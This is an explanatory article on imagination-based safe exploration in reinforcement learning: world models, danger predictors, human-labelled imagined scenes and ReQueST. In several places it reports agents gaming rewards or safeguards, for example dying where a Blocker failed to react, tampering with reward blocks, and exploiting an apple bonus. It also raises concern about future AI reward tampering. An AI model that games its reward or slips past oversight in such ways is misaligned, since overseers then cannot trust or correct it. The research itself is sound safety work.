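# Imagination-based safe exploration with learned world models

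## What safe exploration is, and what a learned model can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that brought more reward. Safe exploration is the problem of learning this way without doing serious harm. Imagination-based methods are one approach to this problem. The agent learns a predictive model of its surroundings, called a world model, tries risky actions in it, and uses the predicted consequences to decide what to do in reality.

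An ordinary reinforcement learner finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid posts only by hitting one. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that, without prior knowledge, a learner that has no model of its surroundings avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received a penalty. The danger is greatest early in training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training while people work nearby. A barrier around the arm would protect them, but that solution doesn't work for a system that has to operate among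 people.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named safe exploration as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They pointed out that common exploration rules either pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, with no attempt to avoid danger. Engineers can often hard-code a safeguard, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works as long as they can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. One remedy the paper suggested was simulated exploration, in which an agent learns about danger in a simulator and then acts more conservatively in the real world. Some real exploration will probably always be necessary, they added, because simulators do not capture complex situations perfectly.

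### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a robot, say, its position, speed and load) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from some point onwards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

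$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

Safety can then only be expressed as a penalty inside the reward, and the size of the penalty is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a trip pays 10 and a collision costs 20, the car comes out ahead whenever one collision allows three extra trips. A higher fine helps, but nobody can work out beforehand what collision rate a given fine will produce. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), notes that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour and too large a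 one may stop the agent from learning anything.

The usual solution is to keep two accounts. Cost is a number recorded for unsafe events, separate from reward, and the budget $d$ is the most cost that the designer will accept. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the standard formulation:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The car's designer now picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets it. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget.

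Someone still has to write the cost function, and the agent incurs no penalty for hazards that the function omits. Critics object that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost for striking a human should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget. That seems right for physical hazards but less obvious for misleading medical advice, which they also list as a danger.

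### Low average cost, no violation, no catastrophe

A budget on expected cost, which limits only the average, is the weakest of three demands that are easy to confuse. If the budget is one unit of cost per trip, a car that scrapes the kerb once on every trip, at one unit per scrape, stays within it. So does a car that drives ninety-nine trips perfectly and incurs a hundred units in a pile-up on the hundredth.

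A stricter requirement is that the cost of every step stay at or below a threshold, whereas the basic CMDP limits only the expected sum of costs. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. A limit on the expected sum could still allow the robot to drop a glass occasionally.

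The most important requirement for this subject is that a catastrophe never happens, meaning a failure that must not occur even once or that nobody can undo. Saunders and colleagues leave the definition to a human overseer, so an action is catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Such a rule applies for the agent's whole life, though it covers fewer events than a limit on every state, which might also forbid crossing a lane marking.

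An agent can be highly reliable at each step and still be likely to fail over a long run. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand at every step, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% over a thousand steps, and disaster is practically certain over ten thousand. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) concludes that if safety is only highly probable at each step, the agent will eventually take a dangerous action with probability 1. The paper therefore sets a harder target, a high probability that the entire run contains no dangerous action.

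Many robotics problems call for something in between, a cap on the probability that anything goes wrong during one episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that such a cap is not equivalent to a cap on expected cumulative cost. The two are related, though, by an inequality that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use to connect them:

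$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

An algorithm that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below some limit also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below that limit, but it may be stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot strays into a forbidden zone on one trip in a hundred and spends ten steps there each time. Its probability of an unsafe step is 0.01 per trip, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1. The robot would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.05 on the probability but violate the same limit on the expected count.

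### Safe at the end, or safe all the way

Each of these demands can apply to the finished policy alone or to every real action taken while learning it. Two algorithms may produce the same flawless driver, one after three crashes and the other after thirty thousand, and they differ only in training-time safety. The CMDP does not distinguish them because it defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues point out, gives no method for exploring acceptably during the search for one. They recommend measuring cost over all of training.

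*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) defines safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) writes this requirement as $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ for every learning episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy used in that episode, $J_c$ is its expected safety cost, and $d is the limit on that cost. The paper sets no such requirement for performance, since a slow or clumsy agent is tolerable while it learns.

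According to Zhao and colleagues, methods that become safe only at the end of training can learn efficiently because they put no hard limits on where the agent may go. Methods that keep every intermediate policy safe need a good deal of prior knowledge, or else start from a safe policy and widen its range cautiously. In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues wrote that the established algorithms for constrained problems, despite their practical success, generally do not guarantee that the constraints hold throughout learning.

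### How an agent learns in imagination

When real mistakes are the problem, a world model can give the agent somewhere else to make them. Dreamer, a general-purpose learning system, is one example. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented its third version, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and collected diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer consists of three neural networks that learn in a loop: the world model, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given state.

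1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards.

2. An encoder compresses each observation, for instance a camera image, into a compact code $z_t$. A second quantity, $h_t$, carries a memory of earlier steps. Together they serve as the state.

3. From this state and an action, the world model computes the next memory, and from that memory alone it predicts the next code, without access to the next image. Training pulls the prediction towards the code of the image that really followed.

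4. Further networks learn to predict, from the same state, the reward and whether the episode continues.

5. Now the imagined rollout can begin. It starts from the code of a stored real observation. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and the reward, the actor picks again, and so on up to a horizon of 16 steps. No motor moves.

6. The critic's estimate stands in for all rewards beyond the horizon. The actor shifts towards actions whose imagined return beat the critic's estimate, and the critic adjusts its estimates to match the imagined returns.

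In the real environment, the actor chooses its actions without further look-ahead. New experience goes into the store, and the loop repeats.

Dreamer predicts reward but not cost, so a fall affects its policy only through lost reward. Safe exploration also needs a cost predictor. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds one and restates the CMDP with the learned model in place of the real environment, so that the policy maximises predicted return while keeping predicted cost within the budget. Imagined rollouts then include costs as well as states and rewards, and a policy that drives off a cliff can be penalised without crashing a real car. However, a policy that stays within the budget in the model may exceed it in reality if the predictions are wrong.

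### What imagination can save and what it cannot create

A learned model could reduce the number of dangerous real trials an agent needs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, note that a real attempt uses time, equipment, energy, and often human effort for supervision and resets. A failure may also leave the robot in a state from which it cannot continue. An imagined failure uses only computation, and the agent can repeat it thousands of times. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, make the case with the example of medicine, where nobody can learn a treatment by trial and error on patients. Saunders and colleagues went further and suggested that an agent with a good world model might learn enough from the safe parts of its environment that it never has to try a catastrophic action. They observe that chemists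 avoid certain chemicals that no human has ever been exposed to.

A world model makes predictions from recorded experience, but it does not create data about places the agent has never visited. Records of a thousand stops on dry road are a good basis for predicting how a car will brake on a dry road beside a cliff, but a poor basis for predicting how it will brake on ice. The cost predictor has even less to learn from. If the records contain no falls, nothing in them marks a fall as costly, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

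Collecting the data to train a world model can itself be unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues start from an existing collection of real trajectories, so that their agent can make its mistakes inside the learned simulator. They note that more recent world models tend to rely on data the agent gathers through potentially unsafe interaction. Dreamer, for example, trains its actor in imagination but also uses it to collect experience in the real environment, from which the model learns. Early in training, both the actor and the model are poor.

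Training also tends to lead the policy to the model's mistakes. Chen and Zhu warn that agents can exploit artefacts of a world model instead of acquiring skills that transfer to reality. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can cut a corner where there is no floor, the imagined return for doing so will be high, and the policy will drift towards it.

It therefore helps to know which predictions are supported by data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience would reduce it, whereas no amount of experience makes the roll of a fair die predictable. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train a group of models, called an ensemble, on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. However, models that have the same gaps in what they learned can agree on a wrong prediction.

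### A robot on a platform

In an invented example, a delivery robot carries parcels across a raised platform by one of three routes. The wide route is the longest and stays well away from the edge. The middle route is shorter and passes closer to the edge. The third route is the shortest and runs right beside the edge. Faster deliveries earn more reward, so a robot that maximized only reward would take the third route.

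A fall has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, and everything else has a cost of 0. Because a trip can contain at most one fall, its expected cost without discounting is the probability of a fall. The budget is $d = 0.05$, so a route is acceptable if the robot falls on it no more than once in twenty trips on average. This limit applies to each trip separately, so a robot that just meets it will more likely than not have fallen at least once after fourteen trips. The probability of a fall on each route depends on things the robot has to learn, such as how far it slides when it brakes with a full load.

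## Learning to predict catastrophes from past failures

The delivery robot's cost stays at 0 until it falls, which is too late for a warning. A danger predictor is a learned classifier that warns earlier by estimating how likely a state or action is to lead to catastrophe. Lipton, Gao and colleagues proposed an early version, called intrinsic fear, in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016, revised 2018). It uses no world model, so the agent has to fail in the real environment to learn to recognise the states that came before each failure. Later methods apply a similar classifier to imagined futures.

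### Why a trained network repeats old disasters

Lipton and colleagues wanted to stop deep Q-learning agents from repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The network keeps training on stored experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a cliff, for example, falls become a vanishing share of that experience. Further training can then shift the estimates near the cliff, with almost no falls in the data to correct them, until the agent walks off the edge again.

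Saunders and colleagues found the same fault in the video game Pong. They declared the bottom of the screen a catastrophe zone and blocked every attempt to enter it, yet the trained agent still tried about 12 times per thousand episodes. An agent that always took its preferred action made 79 attempts per thousand, so random actions were not the main cause. With further learning switched off, the agent made 3 attempts per thousand, and none once the randomness was also removed. A large penalty therefore does not keep an agent safe permanently if the agent can forget it.

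### Adding fear to the learning target

Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the danger predictor, and two lists of states. When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last $k$ states go into the danger list and the earlier ones into the safe list, where $k$ is called the fear radius. Each training batch for the danger predictor takes half its examples from each list, so dangerous states remain half of the training data however rare they become. The predictor's output $F(s)$, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely state $s$ is to lead to catastrophe within $k$ steps. Because of the even mix, $F$ is better read as a score than as a true frequency.

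The Q-network normally learns by moving its estimate towards a target, the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state $s'$. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from that target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The formula omits the discount factor for simplicity. If $r = 1$, the best value estimate for the next state is 20, $\lambda = 10$ and $F = 0.3$, the target is 18 instead of 21, so a safe alternative worth 19 looks better. The agent does not need to know in advance where the dangers are, but it must be able to recognise a catastrophe after it happens.

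Fear could make an agent too timid to do its job, and the 2018 revision includes a theorem that limits this loss. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ per step, and $\eta_F(\pi)$ the same average after subtracting the fear penalty. Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ enters danger states with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy under the penalty, then

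$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\tilde\pi) \;\ge\; \eta_F(\pi^*) \;\ge\; \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because the penalty can only lower a score, and the second because $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy under the penalty. The third holds because the penalty is at most $\lambda$ and applies to at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps $\pi^*$ takes. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, training with the fear penalty lowers reward by at most 0.005 per step.

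The argument assumes that $F$ is zero outside the danger zone and that training finds the best policy under fear. A second theorem allows for an imperfect danger predictor. Its error term shrinks with more training examples but grows with $\lambda$. Both theorems limit the reward that can be lost to fear, but not the number of catastrophes. The condition on $\varepsilon$ also fails where the best rewards lie next to the danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave.

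### How far back fear must reach

In Adventure Seeker, a game that Lipton and colleagues invented, the highest rewards lie next to the catastrophe. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01, plus some noise. The reward equals the position, but beyond 1 the player falls off. The simple solution is to climb until close to the top, then step back. An ordinary deep Q-network found this policy quickly, but then swung between it and one that always climbed, and the player kept falling at a constant rate for as long as training continued. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, intrinsic fear did far better.

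In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the ordinary network typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times. The successful runs with fear failed a few hundred times over millions of steps. Simply replaying old catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary network.

The evidence from Atari video games is less clear. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the agents with fear scored higher in Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway, but in Seaquest they had about as many catastrophes as the ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent learned to accept catastrophes in order to score more points. This is possible because the fear penalty is part of the reward, so a large enough gain in points can outweigh it.

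Cart-Pole also showed why the fear radius matters. In the unsuccessful runs, the predictor gave a danger score above 0.5 for exactly the last five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. The agent can't learn which earlier action to change from a penalty that applies only once failure is inevitable. In the successful runs, the scores changed more gradually, with values between 0.1 and 0.5, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. Similarly, if the delivery robot needs eight steps to stop with a full load, a radius of five is too short.

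If the radius is too wide, the predictor learns nothing useful early in training, because Cart-Pole episodes then last fewer than 20 steps and every state in them counts as dangerous. The researchers therefore raised the fear factor gradually over the first million steps.

### From the present state to imagined futures

The fear radius is a crude substitute for a model of the environment's dynamics. It marks the last $k$ states before a catastrophe as dangerous, regardless of how fast the agent was moving. A world model can predict what will follow from a given state under a given policy, so the classifier only has to recognise the catastrophe itself.

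*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combines model-based reinforcement learning with human intervention in a system called MBHI. Its classifier, the Blocker, comes from Saunders and colleagues, who had a person watch an agent play for about four and a half hours and replace each catastrophic action with a safe one. The Blocker learned to imitate these decisions and then took over from the person. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders and cut deaths in Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

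Because the Blocker judged only the current state and the proposed action, Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment. In Road Runner, the agent could earn extra points by dying at the right time and replaying the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for death in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to react. Correcting mistaken labels and retraining reduced the death rate twentyfold.

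MBHI looks further ahead. Before each real action, it works as follows:

1. The current policy acts inside each of four learned models of the environment, which produces imagined rollouts of up to ten steps.

2. Four Blockers score every imagined step. MBHI averages the scores over the Blockers and the models, then takes the highest average along the rollout.

3. If this score is below a threshold of 0.96 or 0.99, depending on the task, the agent carries out its intended action.

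4. Otherwise a planner tries out many sequences of actions in the learned models. It prefers those with high predicted reward, low predicted danger and a good distance from recorded unsafe states. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and the check starts again.

In one test task, a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier. Its top speed is 0.025 per step, but it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so stopping from full speed takes about twelve steps and a distance of roughly 0.15. Checking one step ahead covers only 0.025, far too little to stop in time, whereas a ten-step rollout covers up to 0.25. In a second version of the task, the puck can stop immediately, so one step is enough.

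Xu and colleagues compared MBHI with a version of Saunders's method that used the same classifier and planner but no imagined rollouts. That version handled the puck that can stop immediately but failed on the slow-braking puck, a robot arm beside a vertical bar, and a four-legged robot in two obstacle courses. MBHI reduced catastrophes in all of these and came close to zero with both pucks. The two systems also differed in their penalties and exploration, so the look-ahead may not account for all of the improvement. Making rollouts longer than necessary brought little further benefit, as expected from the braking distances.

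All five tasks were simulations. The world model needed 100,000 frames of random actions before it could check anything. Someone still has to choose a suitable rollout length for each task, much as with the fear radius.

### Where the examples of catastrophe come from

The main objection to danger predictors is that they need examples of the event they are meant to prevent. With intrinsic fear, the agent gets these examples only by failing, hundreds of times even in a successful Cart-Pole run. That many failures are acceptable in simulation but not on a physical robot.

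Human blocks are one way round this, because each blocked action is a labelled near miss. The limit is human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempts the classifier needs to learn from. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided the danger zone would attempt to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. The safer the agent, the more expensive its remaining mistakes are to find.

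Xu and colleagues limited the human's work to three to five hours by deliberately making their agents less safe. They hid the collision penalty so that the agent would not learn to avoid the obstacle, and they sometimes started the agent near it. Collisions do no harm in a simulator, but using this method in the real world requires a person who always reacts in time to prevent them.

A robot can also detect near misses with a sensor. In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small wheeled robot a cost function that starts to rise when an obstacle is one metre ahead and reaches its maximum at half a metre, so the robot can learn without hitting anything. But the designers had to know beforehand that being close to an obstacle is dangerous, and an unfamiliar hazard has no such simple measure.

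Another approach is to train a danger predictor on recorded violations before the agent starts to learn, as in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020). When the predicted risk exceeds a limit, a separate recovery policy takes control. *Recovery RL* used 20,000 recorded steps for a task in which a robot arm must pull out a block without toppling its neighbours, but 1,000 were still enough. The method did much worse without this pretraining. With it, the ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot.

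Somebody has to produce those recordings, however. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. They acknowledge that this breaks the safety constraints, but it does so under human control, which is better than an unsupervised crash. The approach is still impossible for a catastrophe that nobody may cause even once. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the agent had detected the danger but failed to escape it, perhaps because failure was already unavoidable.

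Failures of weaker agents can help predict the failures of an agent that rarely fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that fell in about one in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a classifier to learn from. They trained a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the same agent and used it to choose difficult starting positions. This method found failures in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid, and 198 times fewer in a driving simulator. It relies on the old and new agents failing in related ways, so the earlier failures provide little information about a weakness that only the final agent has.

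The same limit applies when the surroundings change. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a few environments and tested them in new ones. Changes including a blocking classifier greatly reduced catastrophes in simple grid worlds, but similar methods made no significant difference in CoinRun, a more varied video game. Disagreement within an ensemble still helped predict catastrophes a few steps ahead, so an agent could use it to decide when to ask a person to intervene. People can also label scenes generated by a world model, so they do not have to stage failures in reality.

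### Fear from a few examples, and fear with an expert

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to teach an agent to avoid danger without relying on its own deaths, as a child learns from a parent's warning. Their agent walks along a simulated pavement towards a goal, and the episode ends without a penalty if it steps into the road. The researchers supplied 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching the road and 38 of harmless movement. During learning, the agent receives a penalty whenever its recent views resemble the dangerous sequences closely enough.

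The results are weak. An ordinary learner lasted an average of 115 out of 150 steps. With similarity thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60, the agent lasted 129 and 135 steps, but with a strict threshold of 0.95 it lasted only 108. Every version earned almost no task reward, and an agent that stood still would have survived all 150 steps. An earlier method that compared single images instead of sequences lasted just 61 steps, because it penalised the agent almost constantly and the best policy was to end the episode quickly by dying. The 38 dangerous sequences also came from walking an agent towards the road, so someone already knew where the danger was.

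Hu and colleagues returned to imagined rollouts with a system called SAGE. It calculates fear from the predicted cost and the model's uncertainty over the next few steps, and subtracts it from the learning target, much as Lipton and colleagues did. If fear exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over and the agent learns from the correction. The researchers tested SAGE in simulated traffic based on recorded drives, where they made other cars behave dangerously. After training, it collided in 13.2% of unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 43.8% for a standard learner and 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method. A real wheeled robot completed all 20 trials on each of four indoor courses. Hu and colleagues caution that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, and they do not present SAGE as a guarantee of safety.

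SAGE also depends on a good expert. In the traffic tests, the expert was another policy trained by standard reinforcement learning in the simulator, where it was free to crash. In a real setting, the expert may have to be a person, whose time is again the limit. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) reduces that burden with a learned agent that decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control. A human operator remains ready to take over if the agent fails.

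## Learning what is dangerous from imagined scenes judged by people

Danger predictors such as intrinsic fear learn from failures that actually happened, even if only in a simulator. But people can often recognise danger in a scene that never took place. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method that uses this ability to train an agent that does not know how its surroundings work, what people want from it, or which states are unsafe. A world model generates hypothetical behaviour, a person labels it, and the agent learns from the labels before it starts its task.

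### How ReQueST works

1. The developers record behaviour in the real environment and use it to train a generative model. This is a world model that can also estimate how likely any trajectory, or sequence of states and actions, is to occur. Reddy and colleagues recorded mostly random actions.

2. An optimiser searches for an imagined trajectory that would be useful to ask a person about.

3. The person labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.

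4. An ensemble of neural networks, the reward model, learns to predict the labels. Each label carries a fixed reward, and the predicted reward for a step is the average of the three, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −10, a step that is 80% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be unsafe has a predicted reward of −2.

5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.

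6. Only now does the agent act, choosing its actions with a planner like MBHI's that maximises the predicted reward. Engineers call this model predictive control.

ReQueST treats danger as negative reward and has no separate cost or budget, so someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

Because the person's time is limited, the choice of questions in step 2 matters a great deal. ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined behaviour, each by maximising a different score $J(\tau)$ for a trajectory $\tau$:

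- Uncertain behaviour is behaviour on which the networks in the reward model disagree. A label here is likely to change their predictions.

- High-reward behaviour looks excellent to the reward model. If the person disagrees, the label corrects an error that the agent would otherwise have exploited.

- Low-reward behaviour looks terrible to the reward model. It provides examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

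- Novel behaviour differs as much as possible from everything the person has already labelled. It is most useful early on, when the uncertainty estimates are still poor.

The value of each kind of query depends on the task. In a car-racing video game, leaving out the low-reward queries did the most harm. In a simple navigation task, only leaving out the uncertain queries made a difference.

### Informative scenes and realistic scenes

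The most informative scene may be one that could never happen. ReQueST therefore chooses each query by maximising a sum of two terms:

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the likelihood of the trajectory under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. In one imagined scene, the delivery robot hovers in mid-air beyond the platform, with $J = 5$ and $\log p = -40$. In another, it slides towards the edge with a full load, with $J = 3$ and $\log p = -10$. If $\lambda = 0.01$, the totals are 4.6 and 2.9, so the person judges the hovering robot. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 1 and 2, so the person judges the slide.

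If realism gets too little weight, the person may be unable to make sense of the scene, but too much weight keeps the queries close to the recorded data, so they may miss unusual dangers. In the racing game, unrealistic images were hard to interpret, and the test tracks resembled the training tracks. The best results came from letting the optimiser choose only the actions, while the world model determined everything that followed. The navigation task needed the opposite setting, with no weight on realism ($\lambda = 0$), because the danger was in a part of the map the agent rarely reached in training.

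### A trap the agent never visited

In the navigation task, an agent crosses a square map to reach a goal and must avoid a trap. It starts in the lower left corner during training, far from the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap during testing. Two comparison methods could query only states that the agent had reached in training. They learned about no unsafe states, and their agents entered the trap in 75% of tests and never reached the goal. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), DeepMind's announcement, puts ReQueST's success rate at roughly 60% to 80%, so some of its agents avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

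This experiment tested the queries more than the world model. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand and used a program in place of the person. Each query moved the agent in one step from its starting point to anywhere on the map, so the program was in effect answering questions about locations until the queries found the trap. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

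The racing game did use a world model learned from images, and ReQueST clearly outperformed the same two methods there. But the data for that model came from random driving, which is unsafe. Reddy and colleagues argue that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the burden of collecting its data is spread across them. They also suggest training it on safe human demonstrations.

### Cliffs and blocks in three dimensions

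Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) followed that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, using real people for both the demonstrations and the feedback. Their agent sees a simulated 3D arena in first person and eats apples by moving close to them. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

The arena has two versions. In the cliff-edge version, there are no walls, so the agent can fall off, which ends the episode. The dangerous-blocks version contains two red blocks, and the distance between them determines the reward that a standard learner receives. Touching a block counts as unsafe because it amounts to tampering with the reward signal. Both versions come in three sizes, and the smallest is the hardest because it leaves the least room for error.

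Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, including the edges, without falling off or touching a block. They recorded about 15,000 episodes of up to 15 seconds each.

Feedback took only another 10 person-hours. A contractor watched short imagined clips and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the bottom of the scale as soon as the agent came too close to an edge or a block. The first 500 sketches were of clips with random actions, and the next 200 were of clips with the highest or lowest predicted reward. The researchers did not use the other two kinds of query.

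Simple labels worked much worse than sketches. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so labeling clips as good, neutral or unsafe provided very little information about the task. An agent trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple.

At the cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. A standard reinforcement learner eventually ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard learner, and all of those during training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes, so more careful contractors could reduce the number further.

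The standard learner barely performed the task in the dangerous-blocks arena. It pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode and masked any reward from the apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, helped by a reward that came from human sketches rather than the blocks. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

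These counts leave out some of the trial and error. Rahtz and colleagues chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agents did in the "real" environment, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real-world task. Ideally, developers would test an agent inside the world model before releasing it, but this world model was not accurate enough. In long rollouts, the scene sometimes turned into a jumble of colours.

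The agent also exploited the only hand-written part of the reward, a bonus for eating an apple. The agent received this bonus whenever the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, so it sometimes collected the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

### Removing every unsafe recording

The world model's training data included some real falls and collisions with blocks because the contractors had made mistakes. The agent might have needed these examples to learn what to avoid. To test this, Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording that contained an unsafe state, then trained a new world model, collected new sketches of its imagined clips and trained new reward models. Safety at test time did not change significantly in either arena.

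An agent can therefore learn to avoid a failure that appears nowhere in its data, as long as a person supplies the missing information. The remaining recordings contained no falls, but they showed the edge because the contractors had instructions to go there, so the world model could learn what approaching it looks like. The people who drew the sketches already knew that the edge was dangerous and had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got close. Because the penalty began before the fall, the agent did not need to predict the fall accurately.

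The result does not extend to dangers that are invisible or unlike anything in the recordings. Suppose one panel of the delivery robot's platform is loose but looks just like the others. The world model would predict a safe crossing, and the person watching the imagined clip would have no reason to object.

Some dangers also give no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, which is safe until the robot lets go. Practising with plastic cups might help if the model's predictions carry over to porcelain. Other environments, such as helicopter flight, are so difficult that only a few experts can explore them safely, and 160 hours of their time would be much harder to obtain. The researchers also worry that future AI systems may tamper with their rewards in ways that people cannot recognise, and human labels would not protect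 against this.

### Asking why one clip is better

In July 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed how the imagined scenes are made and how people judge them. They used the racing game, where driving on the grass counts as unsafe. ReQueST's optimiser needed more than three minutes to produce one 50-step clip, so a person would have spent about 242 minutes waiting for the clips used to train its best agent. In their new method, DROPJ, a person drives inside the world model for five minutes and occasionally leaves the road on purpose. The resulting clips were more varied. Agents trained on them also scored higher, though the evidence for this is weak ($p = 0.06$).

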